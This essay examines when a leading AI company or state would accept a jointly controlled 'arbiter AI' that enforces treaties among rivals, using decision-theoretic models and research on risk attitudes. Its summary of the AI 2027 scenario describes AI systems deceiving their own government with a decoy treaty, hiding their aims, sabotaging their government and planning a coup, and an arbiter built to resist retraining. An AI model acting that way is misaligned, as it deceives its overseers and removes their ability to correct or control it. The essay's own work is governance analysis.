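# Why a leading AI developer or state would consent to a jointly controlled arbiter AI

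## What would the leader be agreeing to?

An arbiter AI is an AI system that several powerful parties build and control together to enforce an agreement among them. It would be powerful enough that no single party could overcome it. The parties might be states, such as the United States and China, or AI companies. Their agreement might divide resources, rule out attacks or forbid anyone to build a stronger AI in secret. Nobody has built such a system. The idea comes from people who expect AI to become so capable that whoever controls the best system could overpower everyone else, and who doubt that competitors could then trust one another's promises.

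The leader is the company or state with the most capable AI at a given time. A rival is a company or state close enough behind to affect the leader's choice. Rivals have an obvious reason to want an arbiter, because they may lose everything without one. The leader's consent is harder to get, because the leader may win everything if there is no arbiter. Few writers have studied that consent directly. Most of the relevant research is about AI races and restraint in general, and applying its findings to an arbiter requires further argument.

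The leader might win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, because a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

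Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether a lead was decisive. Readers argued over the American atomic monopoly of 1945 in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and army and most of its factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would hardly have crippled it. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated this way, a small group inside it would have struggled to. Similarly, a company with the best AI in the world may have no decisive strategic advantage of its own, because a government can take over its data centres.

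### The exchange

A leader that accepts an arbiter gives up its chance to dominate. How much it loses depends on how likely it was to succeed, so a leader with a slim lead gives up less than it may think.

The leader also gives up the freedom to change its mind, which is easier to overlook. If it signs an ordinary treaty and a year later is much further ahead than it expected, it can withdraw and accept the diplomatic damage. Once an arbiter is in place, withdrawing means defeating a system that its makers designed to be too strong for any one of them. The leader still shares control of the arbiter, but it can retrain it or switch it off only together with the others. Later presidents or chief executives are bound by the terms even if they dislike them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, an essay on deals that parties can strike only before or early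 in a rapid takeoff of AI, reflects the same concern. It tentatively rates resource-sharing deals between major powers as the most promising kind and the least tractable, and calls for more careful thought about the conditions that would void them.

In return, the leader gets a share of resources that no rival can take away. One comment in the LessWrong discussion of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario in which AI systems end a struggle by treaty, describes how this might work. An arbiter limits one AI system to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and leaves the rest for people to distribute among themselves. It uses robotic police against anyone who takes more, so each share is protected by enforced limits on what everyone else may use.

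A leader that was sure of staying ahead would have little use for that protection, since its own strength would already secure what it had. But leads in AI can be short. Because several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind that scenario, assumed that the leading American company had two strong competitors only one month behind it. For a company in that position, the arbiter is partly insurance in case the company falls behind.

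### Inspectors, laboratories and slowdowns

Several better-known proposals resemble an arbiter but require less of the leader. One is a treaty with inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computation used to train an AI, track AI chips, monitor their use and ban the most dangerous research. If inspectors discover a violation, governments must still decide how to respond, and a powerful enough violator may expect them to do nothing. With an arbiter AI, the parties would agree on the response when they build the system, and it would then act without further approval.

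An agreed slowdown limits how fast everyone moves. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario subtitled "Plan A", has the United States and China ban runaway self-improvement by AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than any person at every mental task, then arrives in 2040, after what Rodriguez and Cox call a "cautious decade" of work on making it safe and spreading its power widely. The two governments order chip makers to supply only licensed customers, and both take part in the audits. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A leader that accepts such a deal gives up speed but may keep its lead, and the deal need not settle who gets what at the end.

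In a shared laboratory, the parties pool their research and build one advanced AI together, which may or may not be used to enforce anything. Parties could also combine these arrangements. They might slow down to gain time to build an arbiter, and they would probably need inspectors while they installed it, because otherwise they would have to trust each other until it was running.

### Where the idea comes from

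Concern about AI races is older than the proposal for an arbiter. Shulman (2011), writing at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared a race towards an intelligence explosion (very rapid improvement of AI by AI) with the nuclear arms race. In the AI race, a small difference in research progress could produce a massive difference in military power, and the work carries a high risk of accidental catastrophe. Shulman concluded that states have more to gain from AI treaties than from nuclear ones, but that AI treaties would be harder to achieve because they are harder to verify and enforce. Both conclusions apply to an arbiter, which is one answer to the problem of enforcement.

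*Superintelligence 28*, a later post from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's discussion of collaboration in the book. When several projects are close to success and the first will get most of the benefit, each has a reason to neglect safety. Collaboration would allow more safety work and slower progress, reduce the damage from conflict and lead to a more equal outcome. Bostrom saw an advantage in agreeing early, while nobody knows who will gain most from the agreement, but noted that people tend not to because few of them think the project important at that stage. For the meantime, he suggested a "common good principle", a norm with no enforcer, under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

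An enforcer does appear in the research agenda on AI governance that the political scientist Allan Dafoe published in 2018. Dafoe set out four kinds of third party that might prevent or end an AI race, in order of strength:

- An international agency sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance.
- A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency also verifies compliance, and authorises states to punish violators.
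- An institution has enough capability of its own to enforce cooperation.
- An authority controls the dangerous technology itself and has a monopoly on developing it, as some American planners proposed for atomic energy after the Second World War.

An arbiter AI is closest to Dafoe's institution with its own means of enforcement, though Dafoe did not say the enforcer would be an AI. Dafoe left open whether great powers would hand over so much power, and asked how to keep such a body from becoming totalitarian. The second question matters as much to the leader as to anyone else, because a system strong enough to enforce the leader's commitments could also harm the leader badly if something went wrong.

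*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists "unsafe development races" among the social conditions that raise the risk of human extinction. One of its 29 research directions is "shareable execution control", which means ways for several parties to jointly control the running of one AI system. If parties can share control of a powerful system, they have less reason to race for sole control of it. The paper treats joint control as a technical problem, which someone would have to solve before anyone could offer a leader an arbiter.

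### The Consensus-1 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of an arbiter at work. It is a forecast written as a month-by-month story with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and the arbiter appears in the slowdown. The leader is OpenBrain, a fictional American company that works ever more closely with the government, and the rival is DeepCent, a Chinese company backed by its state.

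In August 2027 China is two months behind the United States. With AI's help, Chinese AI research moves 10 times as fast as it would with people alone, compared with 25 times for American research. China has 10% of the world's computing power for AI, while American companies together have 70%. China therefore wants an arms-control treaty. American diplomats consider what one might look like, but officials would rather widen the lead, and China's overtures fail.

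That autumn OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead as a result. By December the two countries' AI systems are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power because the President has made the other American companies sell it most of theirs. China fears that this extra computing power will soon give the Americans a permanent lead, and considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown.

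Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. The AI systems advising them are confident that verification could work if each country helped design the monitoring devices on the other's chips and sent inspectors to look for tampering. The two governments still do nothing, for political reasons. Neither wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes the devices can guarantee the other's honesty.

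By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. Its new model, Safer-3, gives the President three options. The United States can do nothing and let China overtake it, race until it can crush China at the risk of a war that might turn nuclear, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. The President chooses to race, under the motto "We win, they lose", reasoning that China may not fight and that, if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before the war goes nuclear. This leader treats a deal as a fallback and sees no disadvantage in postponing it.

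In July, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a deal. DeepCent-2, the latest Chinese system, secretly admits to its American counterpart, Safer-4, that its aims have nothing to do with China's. Because Safer-4 has the stronger side behind it, it gets the property rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more.

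Neither system trusts the other, so they agree to design a third, Consensus-1. Its first imperative is to enforce their treaty, which takes priority over any later order or attempt to retrain it. They will also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries will replace their old chips with these. Not every chip has to be replaced, because once a large majority on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. This goes further than joint control because, as the scenario describes it, even the two governments acting together could not order Consensus-1 to drop the treaty.

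Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy, a peace treaty enforced by the same chips that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. Both governments agree because their AI systems argue that the treaty can be reliably verified, the speed of events worries them, and the public wants a deal. From August, both countries replace their chips in stages on the same schedule, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. (Whether a real leader would keep its word during those months is the commitment problem, in which a good deal fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it.) In 2030, protests for democracy spread through China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup, planned for years by both countries' AI systems, is followed by elections. Other countries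 join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

*AI 2027* notes that this ending is a forecast, not a recommendation. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, and they think it rests on optimistic technical assumptions. They later recommended a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

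The scenario offers less evidence that a leader would consent than its peaceful ending suggests. As long as a deal would have to satisfy the Chinese government, the American side turns it down or lets it lapse. It accepts an arbiter only on terms that secretly favour it, under which it gets most of space and the Chinese government is to be removed. Those terms give it close to the dominance it was racing for, without the war. China's leaders consent because their own AI deceives them about what they are signing. Nobody in the story offers the leader a real compromise backed by an arbiter, with the terms known to both governments, so we cannot learn from the scenario whether the leader would have taken it.

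## When is a sure share worth more than a chance at everything?

Suppose a rival offers the leader a deal. The two will build an arbiter together, and it will guarantee the leader a fixed share of whatever advanced AI makes available. If the leader refuses, they race, and the winner takes everything. Whether the leader should accept depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the leader's chance of winning the race if no catastrophe occurs.
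- *d* is the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe that leaves nobody with anything. One example is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims of its own and its developers can no longer stop it.
- *s* is the leader's share under the agreement, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
- *q* is the chance that the arbiter works as agreed.
- *u* is the value the leader puts on a share, so u(1) is the value of having everything.

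Racing gives the leader everything only if there is no catastrophe and the leader then wins, which has a probability of (1−d)·p. The deal gives it the share s with probability q. If every other outcome is worth zero, the leader should accept when

q·u(s) ≥ (1−d)·p·u(1)

This is the consent condition. The smallest s that satisfies it is the leader's minimum share.

In the simplest case, racing carries no risk of catastrophe (d = 0), the arbiter always works (q = 1) and the leader has a 70% chance of winning (p = 0.7). A risk-neutral leader, who values a share in proportion to its size, needs a share of at least 70%. A risk-averse leader prefers a sure share to a gamble with the same average share, and so will accept less. If value grows with the square root of the share, a quarter of everything is worth half as much as the whole, and the leader accepts a share s when √s is at least 0.7, so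 it needs only 49%. At that minimum, it gives up 21 percentage points of its average share in return for certainty.

A leader needs a larger guaranteed share if the arbiter is unreliable. If the arbiter works only nine times in ten, a risk-neutral leader needs 0.7/0.9, or 78%, and a leader with square-root utility needs the square of that, or 60%.

### What the zeros hide

Valuing both defeat and catastrophe at zero implies that the leader doesn't care whether it loses to a rival or everyone dies. Most governments would presumably much rather lose. For them, the value of catastrophe is well below zero, which makes racing less attractive than the condition suggests.

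The condition also assigns zero to every arbiter failure, although some failures are far worse than others. If the arbiter stops enforcing the treaty, the race resumes and the leader still has some chance of winning. If the arbiter turns against its builders, the result could be worse for the leader than losing the race.

Defeat may also be survivable. A victorious rival might leave the loser with its territory and a modest share of the new resources, out of decency or because taking the rest would be too much trouble. Call that share k, and suppose the leader would be equally lenient if it won. The value of racing becomes

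(1−d)·[p·u(1−k) + (1−p)·u(k)]

If the winner leaves the loser 10% instead of nothing, the smallest guaranteed share the square-root leader would accept rises from 49% to 58%. The leader is risk-averse, so keeping 10% after a loss matters more to it than giving up 10% after a win. A leader that trusts its rival to be merciful therefore has less reason to want an arbiter.

### Adding the rival

A deal also has to satisfy the rival. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two nations deciding whether to deploy one very powerful AI system together. Critch argued that unless joint ownership is attractive enough to both, they will deploy separate, competing systems instead.

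In the example, the rival has the remaining 30% chance of winning, and the same condition gives its minimum share. A deal is possible only if the two minimum shares add up to no more than the whole. The figures below are rounded, and d is still zero.

| How value grows with the share | Chance that the arbiter works | Share a defeated party keeps | Leader's minimum | Rival's minimum | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
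| In proportion | 100% | 0% | 70% | 30% | Nothing |
| In proportion | 90% | 0% | 78% | 33% | 11% too little |
| Square root | 100% | 0% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| Square root | 90% | 0% | 60% | 11% | 28% |
| Square root | 100% | 10% | 58% | 26% | 17% |

When neither side is risk-averse, the smallest shares the two sides would accept instead of racing add up to the whole. They gain nothing by agreeing, and any flaw in the arbiter rules out a deal. If each side values a share at its square root, those minimum shares add up to only 58%, and both sides prefer a deal to a race as long as the leader gets between 49% and 91%.

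Political scientists have a similar result about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight when both sides know beforehand that fighting is costly. Fearon treated war as a costly lottery over something divisible, such as territory. State A wins all of it with probability p and bears a cost c<sub>A</sub> whether it wins or loses. If both states are risk-neutral, war is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to state B. Both therefore prefer to war any peaceful division that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Fearon called this interval the bargaining range.

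Fearon gave the example of two players who can split $100 peacefully, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Risk aversion widens this range of splits, and if both sides are risk-averse, a range exists even when fighting costs nothing. The first row of the table is the special case with no range, because racing costs nothing and neither side minds risk. In a real race, the chance of catastrophe would make racing worth less to both sides, as the $20 does for fighting.

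Fearon's range contains the settlements that both sides would prefer to war if they could rely on them. The arbiter is meant to make a settlement reliable, but it might fail. For two risk-neutral parties, the minimum shares add up to (1−d)/q, so a deal is possible only if q, the chance that the arbiter works, is at least 1−d, the chance that the race passes without catastrophe. The two square-root parties in the example can tolerate a higher chance of failure, but they still need an arbiter with at least a 76% chance of working.

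The range also depends on the stakes being divisible. Fearon thought most disputes could be divided in principle, because states can pay each other or link one issue to another. Mafia families, for example, have reportedly used lotteries to decide who gets construction contracts. Resources in space are easy to divide. A government's hold on power is much harder to divide, and in *AI 2027* the deal that the American side accepts removes the Chinese government.

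The parties can agree to shares that change over time. Critch proved that when two parties disagree about how the world works, a fixed weighting of their interests generally misses possible gains. An efficient joint system would give increasing priority to whichever party's beliefs better predict what the system observes. Since each party thinks its own beliefs are right, each expects its priority to grow, so both may accept starting terms that they would reject as a permanent division. The proof assumes that each party knows what the other believes, a condition that rival governments would probably struggle to meet.

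### How cautious are founders and politicians?

This argument assumes that decision-makers are not risk-seeking. If value grew with the square of the share, the leader in the example would demand 84% and the rival 55%, so no division could satisfy both. A risk-seeking head of state is like a compulsive gambler, willing to take a series of bets that should be expected to end in the loss of the state. Fearon thought such heads of state were rare, but named Hitler as a possible example.

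Besides this plausible argument, there is some experimental evidence, though none of it comes from people who run leading AI companies or great powers. The closest substitutes are business founders and members of parliaments.

*Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2014) compared 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands. Participants chose between a 50% chance of €300 and a sure sum, which rose in steps from €25 to €250. The researchers paid a few randomly drawn participants according to their choices. A risk-neutral person would switch to the sure sum at about €150. On average, entrepreneurs and managers valued the gamble at between €125 and €150, and employees at between €100 and €125.

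Someone with square-root values would have taken €75, so the square-root leader is much more cautious than the typical founder in this experiment. Economists measure this caution with a coefficient that is 0 for a risk-neutral person and 0.5 for someone with square-root values. Koudstaal and colleagues estimate it at roughly 0 to 0.21 for entrepreneurs and managers. At 0.21, the leader in the example would need 64% instead of 49%, and a rival with the same attitude would need 22%. A deal would still be possible, because about a seventh of the whole would be left over, but the arbiter would have to work at least 88% of the time.

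Choices about €300 are weak evidence about choices that could decide a country's future. A person may barely mind risking a few hundred euros but be very cautious with a fortune, especially if more wealth matters little to them beyond some point. The sample also differs greatly from the people who would make such choices, since 17% of the entrepreneurs had no employees. The results did hold when the analysis included only the more successful entrepreneurs and the managers who were chief executives.

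Entrepreneurs did show less loss aversion than managers, meaning a weaker tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Koudstaal and colleagues measured this by offering an even chance of winning €6 or losing some amount between €1 and €10. On average, employees weighed losses 1.23 times as heavily as gains, managers 1.18 times and entrepreneurs 1.11 times. A founder with this lower loss aversion would value the arbiter less as insurance, because the prospect of losing an existing position would deter them less.

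Lotteries may also be the wrong test of founders' willingness to take risks. Koudstaal and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Holm and others found that Chinese entrepreneurs were no more willing than other people to take lottery-style risks, but were more willing to take risks that depended on trust or competition. An AI race is a competition, so founders may be more willing to enter one than their choices in lotteries suggest.

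In a late 2011 survey by Heß, von Scheve and colleagues (2013), *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population*, members of the Bundestag rated themselves as far more willing to take risks than average people did, and significantly more than the self-employed did. Such self-ratings deserve some suspicion, because the Dutch entrepreneurs also rated themselves as more willing to take risks than managers did, yet made much the same choices when money was at stake.

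### Gambling to avoid a loss

The calculations so far assume that a leader is either cautious or bold in every choice. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, gives a reason to doubt this. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, which is whatever they regard as neutral. They tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to take risks when choosing between losses.

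The basic findings are robust. Ruggeri et al. (2020) repeated 17 of the original 20 choice problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated 94% of the results, although most of the effects were smaller than in 1979. However, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a replication of later work by Tversky and Kahneman, most participants avoided risk even when choosing between losses. The share who did so was 56%, compared with 84% when choosing between gains.

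Two other patterns from the 1979 work affect the consent condition. People place extra value on a guaranteed outcome, which would favour the arbiter if the leader thought it sure to work, but less so if the leader had doubts. People also give small probabilities too much weight. A leader with a 95% chance of winning may worry about the other 5% more than the condition implies it should, and so accept a smaller share. Its rival may overrate its own 5% chance and hold out for more.

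Politicians are also more willing to gamble when a choice is described in terms of losses. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel a well-known problem about a disease that would kill 600 people. Some chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Others saw the same options described as losses, with 400 people dying for certain or a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die. According to the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41% of the politicians gambled in the first version and 80% in the second. Among 1,557 ordinary citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%. The gap was narrower among the Israeli members, at 53% and 69%, but only 29 of them took part.

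Other experiments found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Sheffer and Loewen, in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that wording affected choices among 440 local politicians in the United States. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, used both decisions with real rewards and imaginary political ones, and found that Dutch members of parliament departed from expected-utility theory somewhat less than other people did. The politicians in *How politicians make decisions under risk* were less risk-averse than students when choosing between gains, and less risk-loving when choosing between losses. Holding office may make people a little steadier, but their willingness to take risks still depends on whether they face gains or losses.

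Sheffer and colleagues also found two habits among politicians that would make it harder to leave a race already under way. They asked 382 members of parliament whether to put another $100 million into a government loan programme that had returned less than planned, and 84% said yes, compared with 71% of citizens. Politicians were also more likely than citizens to favour whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. A government that has already spent heavily on AI might see racing as the status quo and the arbiter as a departure.

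### Is a leader that fears being overtaken facing a loss?

In the basic example, the leader's reference point is having nothing, so every share is a gain and 49% is enough. If the leader already thinks of the future as its own, anything short of everything is a loss. With the square root applied to the amount lost, accepting a share s hurts by √(1−s), while racing carries a 30% chance of losing everything, which hurts by 1. The leader accepts only if √(1−s) is no more than 0.3, so it needs at least 91%. A rival whose reference point is still having nothing needs at least 9%, so 91% to 9% is the only split both would accept.

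A leader might also measure gains and losses from 70%, the average share it would get by racing. If it weighs losses twice as heavily as equal gains, the smallest guaranteed share it would accept is about 70%. The odds of winning are the same in all three cases, so changing the reference point alone moves the leader's minimum from 49% to 91%.

The fear of being overtaken can make a leader either more or less willing to accept a treaty. If the leader treats first place as its baseline, it will see both falling to second and a treaty that makes it an equal as losses. It may then gamble on winning outright, as the President does in *AI 2027*. But the arbiter's terms don't have to impose a loss, unlike the sure option in the disease problem. Suppose the leader has 70% of the world's computing power for AI and the treaty guarantees it 70% of future resources. It then keeps its relative position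 for certain, while it could lose that position by racing. A loss-averse leader that fears falling behind should find this deal more attractive than a leader that feels secure would. The rival might accept it too, because 30% is well above the 9% it would need with square-root values.

Much also depends on whether the leader cares more about wealth or rank. Even a small share of the resources in space would far exceed what any country owns today, so a leader that compares the offer with its present wealth would gain enormously, and the ordinary preference for a sure gain would favour the arbiter. A leader that cares more about rank could see the same offer as a loss of status.

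Linde and Vis found that votes seemed to matter more than policy in setting politicians' reference points, the baselines from which they judge gains and losses. An elected president could therefore see a generous treaty as a loss if voters would consider it surrender. Even a poor treaty could seem like a gain if the public was frightened and wanted a deal.

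## Do actors whose wants can be satisfied gain from sharing?

A leader who values resources by their square root needs 49% of the total, whether the total is one planet or a million galaxies. A larger total lets a leader accept a smaller share only if the value of extra resources falls off faster than the square root implies. It might, since most of what people want for themselves and their countries takes a limited amount of resources.

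An actor is resource-satiable if a small part of the available resources nearly meets its wants. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagined an economy so large that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, along with futuristic health care and entertainment. The world economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or double about six times. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, but the economist Robin Hanson has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence. A rich enough state could then give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life for 0.1% of its GDP. Bostrom and colleagues concluded that in such a world, whether the powerful were at least minimally generous, which they called "epsilon-magnanimity", would matter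 more than how generous they were.

They were writing about public policy, but the reasoning extends to a leader deciding whether to accept an arbiter. In the running example, replace the square root with a curve that levels off:

u(s) = (1−e^(−10s))/(1−e^(−10))

The denominator sets the value of having everything to 1. On that scale, a tenth of the total is worth 0.63 and half is worth more than 0.99. A leader with a 70% chance of winning needs a guaranteed share of about 12% to do as well as it would by competing, and its rival needs about 4%. An even split would give each of them nearly all the value of total victory, with no risk of defeat.

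The 10 in the exponent is an assumption about how large the total is compared with what the leader wants. If the total were twice as large, the 10 would become 20 and the leader would need 6%. If it were half as large, the leader would need 24%.

A deal can leave a large surplus even if only one side's wants can be satisfied. The table assumes a perfect arbiter and no risk of catastrophe. A "linear" party values each additional unit as much as the last.

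| Leader's wants | Rival's wants | Leader's minimum | Rival's minimum | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | Satiable | 12% | 4% | 84% |
| Satiable | Linear | 12% | 30% | 58% |
| Linear | Satiable | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Linear | Linear | 70% | 30% | Nothing |

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom give an extreme case in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They imagine digital minds that can turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than people can. If these minds got 99.99% of everything and people got 0.01%, someone who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing would consider this 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. By ordinary human standards, it might still be more than 90% as good as people having everything, because the total would be so much larger than today's. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe such a split than to keep one side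 from later trampling the other, which is the job of an arbiter.

Even a leader whose wants can be satisfied will reject an arbiter that is too unreliable. No share is worth more to the leader than the whole, so the consent condition fails whenever the arbiter's chance of working is lower than the leader's chance of winning the race outright. A leader with a 95% chance of winning would accept as little as 30% of the total from an arbiter that is certain to work, but would reject even 100% from one with a 90% chance of working. Such a leader should therefore bargain harder over how the parties build the arbiter than over its own share.

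Abundance also makes defeat less frightening. If the winner can be trusted to leave the loser 10%, which already meets most of the satiable leader's wants, the smallest share that leader would accept rises from 12% to 22%.

### When the parties want different things

Compromise can benefit parties that want different things, even if their wants can never be fully satisfied and they aren't averse to risk. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value of racing is 50 for each.

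The welfarists could instead propose to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robot animals for people who mainly enjoy watching wildlife. If the ecologists think this is 60% as good as victory, both sides get 60 for certain instead of an average of 50.

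The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the leader places 80% of the total value on the solar system and 20% on everything beyond it, while the rival's priorities are the reverse. Both are risk-neutral, so racing is worth 70 to the leader and 30 to the rival. If the leader takes the solar system and the rival takes the rest, each gets 80. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* describes the general result that each side can get more of what it wants than its share of power.

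Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists other differences that could let parties gain from trade. Some may want resources soon while others are happy to wait. They may also have different attitudes to risks that no technology can remove, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Sometimes the same resources can serve two aims. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could together create a society whose members have both.

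The gains from such trades are limited, and the limit is lower for the leader. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two parties with linear values and equal resources can at most double what they have by trading, since neither can do better than getting everything it wants. If the leader has a 70% chance of winning, the best possible trade raises its expected value from 70 to 100, while the rival's more than triples, from 30 to 100.

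The gains also shrink when the parties want the same thing. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship but worship different gods. Each could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper. Two governments that both want to lead the world have the same problem, even if they have much else in common.

Larger gains are possible from goods that many parties value. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, which everyone values equally. If they all build civilisations instead of simulations, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, and so ends up a thousand times better off. With only two equal owners, switching benefits both only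 if each values the shared good more than half as much as its private one. A leader and a single rival may have few such goods, apart from avoiding a disaster that would destroy them both.

### A joint laboratory

An actor gives up even less by sharing something that can be copied. Goldstein and Salib (2025) based their proposal in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* on this. They considered AI disarmament hopeless because a country that agrees not to build advanced AI also gives up medical cures, new technologies and great wealth, whereas one that agrees to build fewer nuclear missiles can spend the money on housing or schools. But an AI model is computer code, so the leader can give its rival a copy and go on using the original as before, and the rival catches up at once.

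A promise to share would not be enough, because either country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two governments to back a single laboratory, perhaps by merging OpenAI with China's DeepSeek, and make it the best in the world. It would recruit the top researchers from both countries and receive both governments' AI investment. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead, each country would know it had the best available model.

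The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately to each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally. A country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival could run only about one copy for every 10,000 the rival ran, so having the same model would do little to reassure it.

Goldstein and Salib write that peace requires only "giving up a shot at ruling the world". That is nearly true of the model, but two countries can't use the same chip at full capacity at once. In *AI 2027*, American companies have 70% of computing power and China has 10%. Splitting their combined share equally would leave each side with 40%, so the leader would lose 30 percentage points. A leader that cared about staying ahead would object strongly, but one whose wants could be satisfied might not mind, especially if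 the supply of chips was growing fast.

An arbiter could offer that leader better terms by enforcing an unequal division that lets the leader keep its 70%. It could also stop either country from building a better model elsewhere, which a joint laboratory can only discourage. But a government can leave the laboratory and take its copy of the model with it, while an arbiter would be designed to make leaving almost impossible.

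### Wants that never level off

The argument that a leader gives up little by compromising is weaker if the leader has even one want that can never be fully satisfied. Forethought gives several non-altruistic examples: someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want ever more copies of themselves, collect galaxies, or want as many shrines to their own image as possible. Many moral views are also linear. For example, a person who wants the greatest total happiness values the millionth happy world as much as the first.

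Tomasik described an even harder case, a party that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Such a party is risk-seeking, though Tomasik thought such parties were rare.

Even if these wants are weak compared with safety and comfort, they can outweigh everything else if nothing limits them and total resources are large enough. In one model from Forethought's 2026 essay, the value people get from ordinary goods grows with the square root of what they spend, while each dollar spent on simulations of themselves adds a small constant value. A person with $100 trillion would spend $400 on ordinary goods and nearly all the rest on simulations. Almost all the value of that fortune would come from the simulations, so this person would be about as hard to satisfy as a risk-neutral leader and would need a share of nearly 70%. Abundance makes compromise easier between parties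 whose wants can be satisfied, but it also increases the weight of any linear want they have.

Consent depends on how much of the value of having everything comes from wants that level off. If these wants supply nine-tenths of that value and linear wants supply the rest, the leader in the running example needs a 14% share, compared with 42% if they supply half. A leader can therefore always want more and still accept a modest share, provided that the first part of what it gets matters much more to it than the rest.

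Bostrom raised a related doubt in 2014. *Superintelligence 28* reports that he thought people's diminishing returns to resources might make it easier to compromise over the future. But those returns may diminish more slowly once resources can buy extra time to live, instead of entertainment nobody has time to enjoy. Bostrom and colleagues later added that people who expect a very long life may start to care about benefits in the remote future, because they might live to enjoy them.

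Longer life alone probably doesn't make a leader hard to satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> stars are within reach, assuming there are no other civilisations. Even at the lower figure, 12% of the stars would give a country of 1.4 billion people more than 80 million each. Using up that many would take a different kind of want, such as a wish to create ever more people or copies.

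The timing of the offer also matters. In his essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Eric Drexler compares futures by how much better they look from today's position. Suppose two parties now have equal resources, and each values every doubling of its holdings equally. If the total grows by half, a party gains about two and a half times as much value from a 90% share as from a 50% share. If the total grows a thousandfold, the gain from the larger share is less than 9% greater. Drexler stressed that this depends on making a single decision before the growth happens, because a long series of small decisions would look different at each step.

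Forethought similarly argues that people who struck a deal today might get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of. Once they were very rich, they would already have those goods and would have only their linear wants left to bargain over. A leader may therefore accept a share before its AI makes it rich but refuse the same share afterwards.

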